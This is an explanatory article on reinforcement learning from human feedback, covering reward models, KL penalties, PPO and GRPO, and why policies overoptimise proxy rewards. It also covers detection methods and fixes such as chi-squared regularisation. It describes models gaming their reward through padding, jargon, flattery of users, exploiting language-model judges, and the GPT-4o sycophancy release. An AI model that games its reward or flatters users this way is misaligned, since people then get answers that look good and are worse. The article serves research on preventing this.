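# Reward hacking and unstable optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and methods that address both

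## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for tasks where most people can recognise a good response but nobody can write down a rule that defines one. Two problems are common. In reward hacking, the language model drifts towards responses that score well without being good. In unstable optimisation, training swings, stalls or collapses because of the way it computes its updates. Both problems appear in the last of RLHF's three stages, so most of what follows concerns that stage.

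Researchers first developed RLHF around 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a language model, which was trained to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The three-stage recipe became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still treats these three stages as the standard pipeline.

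### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions at random with given probabilities. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

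In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to imitate responses written by people. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. The result is the initial model, π₀, from which reinforcement learning starts.

As a toy example, suppose the initial model gives only three possible responses to some prompt. The plain response is correct but bare, and has probability 0.60. The good response is correct and complete, and has probability 0.39. The padded response, with probability 0.01, is long and confident but hides its answer among filler, which makes it worse than the plain one. Real prompts have vastly more possible responses, but the arithmetic is the same.

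Imitation requires someone to write an example answer, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer. Comparing two responses is easier than writing one, so the next stage collects comparisons. Asking people for scores works less well. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs.

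A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the response that a labeller preferred and y_l for the one that lost, it minimises the loss

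L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

where E is the average over the comparisons in the data.

In the toy case, the reward model scores the plain response 0, the good one 1 and the padded one 3. These scores are the proxy reward. The true reward, meaning the quality the scores are meant to measure, is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. The reward model therefore wrongly predicts that people will choose the padded response over the good one 88% of the time. A comparison in which a labeller chose the good response over the padded one would add 2.13 to the loss, while the opposite choice would add 0.13, so enough such comparisons would correct the error. But only about one in fifty pairs sampled from the initial model contains a padded response, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

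The formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The predictions are unlikely to be near-perfect, because the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

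### The objective and its exact solution

The third stage is reinforcement learning against the reward model. If the only aim were to maximise the average score, the best policy would give the top-scoring response every time. In the toy case it would always pad. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that even with a perfect reward model, the policy would collapse onto one response and lose its variety and any useful measure of its own uncertainty.

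RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the initial model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The average runs over the responses that π gives, so the divergence grows large when π often gives responses that π₀ almost never gave. A policy that always pads has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.6. The full objective, which the policy should maximise, is

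J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it keeps the responses varied, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derive in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The steps are short. Take a single prompt and divide the objective by −β, which turns maximising into minimising:

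minimise Σ_y π(y|x) · [log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

The term r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That divisor is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

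Each response's new probability is its initial probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The toy case gives the following results at β = 1.

| Response | Initial probability | Proxy reward r | True reward | π₀ · exp(r) | Exact solution π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Good | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 3 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

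The products add up to Z = 1.86, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. The average proxy reward rises from 0.42 to 0.89. The average true reward also rises, from 0.38 to 0.46, because the good response gains more probability than the padded one. Training at this β is therefore worthwhile, even though the padded response becomes eleven times as common.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the initial model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They value this interpretation because it separates choosing a target from reaching it, and so distinguishes two kinds of failure. Roughly, reward hacking is a fault in the target, since a wrong r gives a wrong π*, while unstable optimisation is a failure in the process of training towards it.

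Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approximate it. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training gets on a small model with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimum by sampling. After two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

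### One training step

Training repeats the same loop many times.

1. The current model, πₜ, which is the policy at step t, generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response. In many implementations the program then subtracts the penalty, β · log[πₜ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], from the score.
3. The program computes an advantage A for each response: how much better it scored than the average response to the same prompt.
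4. An optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average of ρ·A, where ρ = π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x) is the probability ratio, the response's new probability divided by its old one. Responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
5. The adjusted policy becomes the new current model, and the loop starts again with fresh samples.

Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so the program usually makes several updates on each batch; Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Weighting by the probability ratio ρ, which equals 1 at the start, corrects for this, but the correction becomes unreliable as the current policy moves further from the outdated one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal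 Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), therefore adds clipping, a rule that removes the incentive to push the ratio past a limit. In language models, PPO usually works with ratios for single tokens instead of whole responses.

Computing the advantage requires an estimate of the average score, which common algorithms obtain in different ways. PPO trains a value model, a separate network that uses the prompt and the tokens so far to predict the remaining reward. The value model makes it possible to compute a separate advantage for each token, but it is often as large as the policy and has to be updated as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their value model with the reward model's weights.

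Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The current model generates a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also uses a group. It compares each response's score with the average score of the other G − 1 responses and does not divide by the standard deviation.

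Suppose that at the first step, when the penalty is still zero, the initial model generates four responses to the toy prompt: two plain, one good and one padded. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1. A perfectly trained value model would predict 0.42, the true average score under the initial model.

| Estimate of the advantage | Plain | Good | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a perfect value model | −0.42 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
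| GRPO | −0.82 | 0 | 1.63 |
| RLOO | −1.33 | 0 | 2.67 |

The good response is better than average, but GRPO and RLOO both give it no credit here because one padded response has raised the group's average to the good response's reward. Only about 4% of groups of four would contain a padded response at this point. In a more typical group, with two plain and two good responses, GRPO gives the good ones an advantage of +1. The group average is therefore a noisy estimate that depends on which other responses are sampled. Larger groups reduce the noise, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. However, GRPO keeps only two copies of the language model in memory, the policy and the reference model, while PPO also needs the value model.

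### Staying near the initial model and near the current model

Two different models act as anchors in this procedure, and it is easy to confuse them. Both appear in the GRPO objective as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it. For each prompt, the policy maximises the group average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The ratio ρᵢ compares the policy with the current model, which generated the samples, and ε sets the clipping limit. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the initial model.

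Staying near the current model limits how far the model moves in one step, but not how far it moves over the whole of training, because the current model changes with every step. For example, if a response's probability can change by at most 20% per step, the padded response can still go from 0.01 to about 0.11 in thirteen steps, because its probability ratio starts again from 1 at each step.

The initial model stays fixed during training, so the policy's distance from it can build up over many updates. When the padded response's probability reaches 0.11, the penalty at β = 1 subtracts about 2.38 from its score of 3, leaving 0.62. The good response, at a probability of 0.57, also ends up with 0.62. So does the plain response, which gains from the penalty term because its probability has fallen. Since all three responses now score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.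 This policy is the same as the exact solution. The penalty determines where training settles, but it doesn't limit how far a single update can move the policy.

The term "KL penalty" can refer to two different penalties, both with a coefficient called β. The penalty in RLHF ordinarily measures the distance from the initial model, while the one Schulman and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping measures the distance from the current model.

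## What reward hacking is and why it happens

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, while the true reward stalls or falls. This happens in the toy example when β is low enough. The table shows the exact solution for three values of β, with the initial model for comparison.

| β | Plain | Good | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
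|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | −0.15 |

The average proxy reward rises as β decreases. The average true reward peaks at about 0.48, near β = 1.3, and drops below the initial model's 0.38 once β is under about 0.8. It falls steeply because lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the factor exp(r/β) from 2.7 to 7.4 for the good response and from 20 to 403 for the padded response.

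### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, because if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only when one of them is constant. In the toy case, moving probability from the good response to the padded one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

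*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the initial model, because a test that nearly every proxy fails can't separate an adequate reward model from a useless one. Under this definition, hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's responses, but optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. The toy reward model meets both conditions. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.72 under the initial model, and a policy that always pads has a true reward of −1. The policy at β = 1 has not hacked the reward by this standard, because its true reward of 0.46 is still above the initial model's 0.38. The broader definition does count the fall from the peak true reward as hacking, and most experiments look for that peak.

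An inaccurate reward model does no harm while nobody optimises against it. The toy reward model is equally wrong about padding in the first and last rows of the table, but the initial model pads only 1% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues also exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, training on the true reward with its sign flipped would make responses worse, but few people would call that hacking.

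Longer responses are not proof of hacking either, because people may want them. If readers also rated the padded response 3, matching the reward model's score, the bottom row of the table would be a success. Testing for hacking therefore means checking whether people still prefer the longer response when the extra length adds no content.

When training fails, the proxy reward swings, collapses or never rises. The policy in the bottom row, however, is the exact optimum for its β.

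### Selection favours overrated responses

Reward hacking doesn't require training. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. The true reward of the returned response can rise and then fall as n grows. The toy example shows this too.

| n | Chance of returning the padded response | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
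|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.27 | −0.27 |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so these true rewards would be the same if the padded response scored 300 instead of 3. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a general formula. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the scores, where u = 1 is the top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

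V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies in the top 1% of scores, where the padded response falls in the toy case. V(n) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, but a decrease in a small region at the top can be enough, so a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail.

The top scores are unreliable partly because of plain selection. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated random error. Responses with high scores then tend to be those with lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which quality and error both follow normal distributions and the error averages zero. With μ for the average quality,

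E[quality | score = s] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, a response that the proxy scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. Normally distributed errors of this kind therefore explain disappointing gains, but not a decline in true reward.

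Other errors do produce a decline. Gui and colleagues show that when quality has an upper and a lower limit, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often than normal errors, the gain from a larger n levels off. With even heavier tails, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen response, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random choice if they are largest for the worst responses. In one such simulation, the true reward declined even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

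*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, under strong assumptions about how often the model produces good responses, best-of-n can be optimal at a well-chosen n, but that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in robot-control models, where a larger n favours actions whose predicted scores are too high.

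### The policy moves away from the reward model's training data

Training adds a cause of reward hacking that best-of-n sampling lacks, because it changes which responses are common. Padded responses were rare in the toy comparisons, so labellers had little chance to correct the reward model's error on them. At β = 0.5 they make up more than half of the policy's responses, so that error now affects most of what the policy produces.

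Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. They expect failures of this kind to be the main reason the true reward falls in their experiments, since normally distributed errors alone would only slow its rise. They reach this explanation by elimination, but Gui and colleagues' results show that heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause.

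If reward hacking arises partly because the model's responses shift during training, collecting new comparisons should help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly retrained the reward model on updated feedback and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round.

### The reward model learns surface features

Many of a reward model's errors are systematic. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model can predict labellers' choices fairly well from length alone. Padding then raises the score without adding information. Agreeing with the user raises it in a similar way, since people often favour responses that take their side. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

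Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such shortcuts to compression. A reward model has to reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to a single number, so very different responses can get the same score. Features that are easy to detect tend to survive this reduction. They are also easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so the policy learns them early. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits what happens in practice. When *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO, the smoothed proxy reward rose while the responses added citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. Accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

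### The founding experiment

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of humans. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

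The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and fitted one curve to each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial model. The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the later loss, and both are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the initial model, where its slope would be infinite.

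For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

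Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to change the score by the same amount. The same divergence can therefore mean mild optimisation under reinforcement learning and severe overoptimisation under best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

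"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as ending the run early would. The researchers warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's built-in restraint on moving away from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial model, and they could not explain why.

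### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Its errors were half those of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more heavily on response length.

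The same rise and fall occurs when the reward doesn't come from a standard reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical prompts against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and measured the gold score on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. With science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

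Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial model can't raise this limit. The limit explains why gains run out, but not why they reverse.

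Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, both for best-of-n and when they reweighted sampled responses by exp(r/β), as in the exact solution. More data therefore helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. With the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M, though they clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. The researchers did not train a policy or collect human judgments.

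Other recent experiments suggest that the decline is less universal than Gao and colleagues' curves imply, at least for best-of-n at moderate n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall up to n = 256 and had to use reinforcement learning to study the effect. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. Response quality clearly rose and then fell in only one of those six. In three others, picking the top-scoring response was harmful from the start, including with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. The study used only 32 responses per prompt, so quality could still decline at larger n.

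### Two cases from production

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

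OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The case fits the pattern of a policy exploiting people's liking for agreement. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

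OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a less harmful case more precisely. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. One reward signal was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score responses with those words above other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and inherited the habit.

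### How to detect it

Proxy scores alone don't show where the proxy reward is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n sampling, and the responses chosen by the standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is more informative, but studies disagree about how much more. Gui and colleagues found that ranking accuracy predicted harmful best-of-n selection about as well as their own measure of the top scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), citing earlier work, describes accuracy alone as a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. It also notes that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so a gain after training doesn't prove that the reward was good.

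The share of correct answers is the most direct test when answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code. For other tasks, researchers rely on gold models, people, or language models acting as judges.

It is practical to score every checkpoint of a run with a gold model, and in a synthetic experiment the gold score is the true reward by definition, so researchers can see exactly when the proxy and gold scores diverge. But a gold model can't reveal a flaw it shares with the proxy, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. It also can't reveal a gap between the labels and what people wanted. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reduced the risk of missing a shared flaw by checking its results against two gold models and a language-model judge, which agreed on the direction of the effects.

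A language-model judge can follow written instructions, so it can look for a named fault such as flattery or an unsupported claim. But judges have biases. For example, the larger judge in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* favoured whichever response came first, with an average probability of 0.59. Judges also become much less trustworthy once a policy trains against them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges without task-specific training are easy to exploit in school-level mathematics. The policy exploited them with ordinary-looking wrong solutions, which a filter for odd-looking responses would have missed.

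Human raters come closest to measuring the true reward, and they can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's expert testers did. But they are slow, often disagree with each other, and are poor at catching faults that please them. When GPT-4o flattered its trial users, for example, their ratings favoured it.

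## Remedies aimed at reward hacking alone

A fixed reward model will be wrong about some responses. Developers can limit reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the initial model, or by lowering the scores of responses that the reward model may have overrated. The standard defence is a KL penalty on the policy's divergence from the initial model.

### What the KL penalty protects and what it costs

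The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of response that labellers compared, and removing it can leave a model worse than it was before training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, and a larger language model judged them against human-written ones. The judge preferred the initial model's summaries 25.6% of the time. PPO with a KL penalty raised this to 40.2%, while PPO without one lowered it to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern using a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. The initial model scored 16.37, compared with 16.81 after training with a KL penalty and 9.16 after training without one.

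The drawback is that the penalty depends only on how far a response's probability has moved, not on whether the reward model is right about that response. In the toy example, an excellent response with the same initial probability and score as the padded response would end up just as common. A β large enough to hold back bad responses therefore also holds back good ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, saw this when they trained a policy against a single reward model with 25% of its training labels flipped. They needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining, and final performance suffered considerably. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like stopping training early.

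The penalty also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the probability ratio. At β = 1, a score 10 points higher is enough to multiply a response's probability relative to others by 22,000. The policy's protection therefore depends on how rare very large scoring errors are.

### When a tiny KL divergence allows unlimited hacking

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the initial model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there is a policy that reaches any chosen average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the initial model as close to zero as you like.

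Suppose the initial model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³ for large t, which is a heavy tail. If that probability rises to 10/t and the relative probabilities of responses on each side of t stay the same, the responses above t contribute at least (10/t)·t = 10 to the average proxy reward. These responses are 10t² times as common as before but still rare, so the KL divergence is only about (10/t)·log(10t²). The table compares this with an exponential tail, which is not heavy.

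| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or somewhat more in every row. In the last row, the policy hacks once in 10,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the initial model, so its true reward hardly changes. With the heavy tail and β = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.0024 from a gain of 10. Replacing 10 with a larger number increases the gain, and a high enough threshold makes the divergence small again. With the exponential tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 at any threshold.

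The exact solution π* doesn't exist for a heavy-tailed reward, because its normalising sum Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the initial model's responses, is infinite at every β.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the initial model, but training may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 sequences from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences whose scores from one reward model were too high, but the best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would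 produce a divergence of 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

The condition that a reward model's errors be independent of response quality is the less likely one to hold. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured could not occur, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on quality. In Gui and colleagues' simulation, the errors were largest on the worst responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors on mediocre responses alone are enough to cause a decline. Nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, so selecting for high scores eventually brings quality back to the average.

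Capping the reward would remove the unbounded gain, but it erases real differences above the cap. This matters when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

A different measure of distance can make rare responses more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1]² = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1

where the average E runs over the policy's responses. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A policy that always pads has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. In the heavy-tail example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and rises tenfold with each row, so hacking gets more expensive as it gets rarer. This protection has a limit too. If the tail is so heavy that the scores have infinite variance,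 as with 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared cost of the same construction also shrinks to zero.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the divergence with an extra factor of one half. With that convention, the best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by

1 + (r(x,y) − m)/β

where m is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and any negative factor becomes zero. The factor grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the toy example, this changes the result considerably.

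| Penalty | β | Plain | Good | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | −0.15 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared | 0.42 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.03 | −0.03 |

The two coefficients are on different scales, so the fair comparison is between the peak true rewards, which are 0.86 with chi-squared and 0.48 with KL. Hacking still happens with chi-squared when β is low enough.

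The toy example favours chi-squared because the overrated response is also the rarest. If the rare response deserved its score of 3, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.42 would produce it only 7% of the time, compared with 54% for the KL policy at β = 0.5. Chi-squared suits cases where high scores on rare responses are usually mistakes.

Laidlaw and colleagues justify the change with a lower limit on the true reward. Let G be the policy's gain in average reward over the initial model, σ the spread of that reward under the initial model, and k the correlation between the two rewards there. Then

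G_true/σ_true ≥ (1/k) · [G_proxy/σ_proxy − √((1 − k²) · χ²(π‖π₀))]

The correlation in the toy example is 0.72. For the KL solution at β = 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.076, and the actual gain is 0.082. At β = 0.5, it guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.58, and the actual fall is 0.53. The bound can therefore show that a policy hasn't hacked its reward, but computing it requires k, and measuring k requires the true reward.

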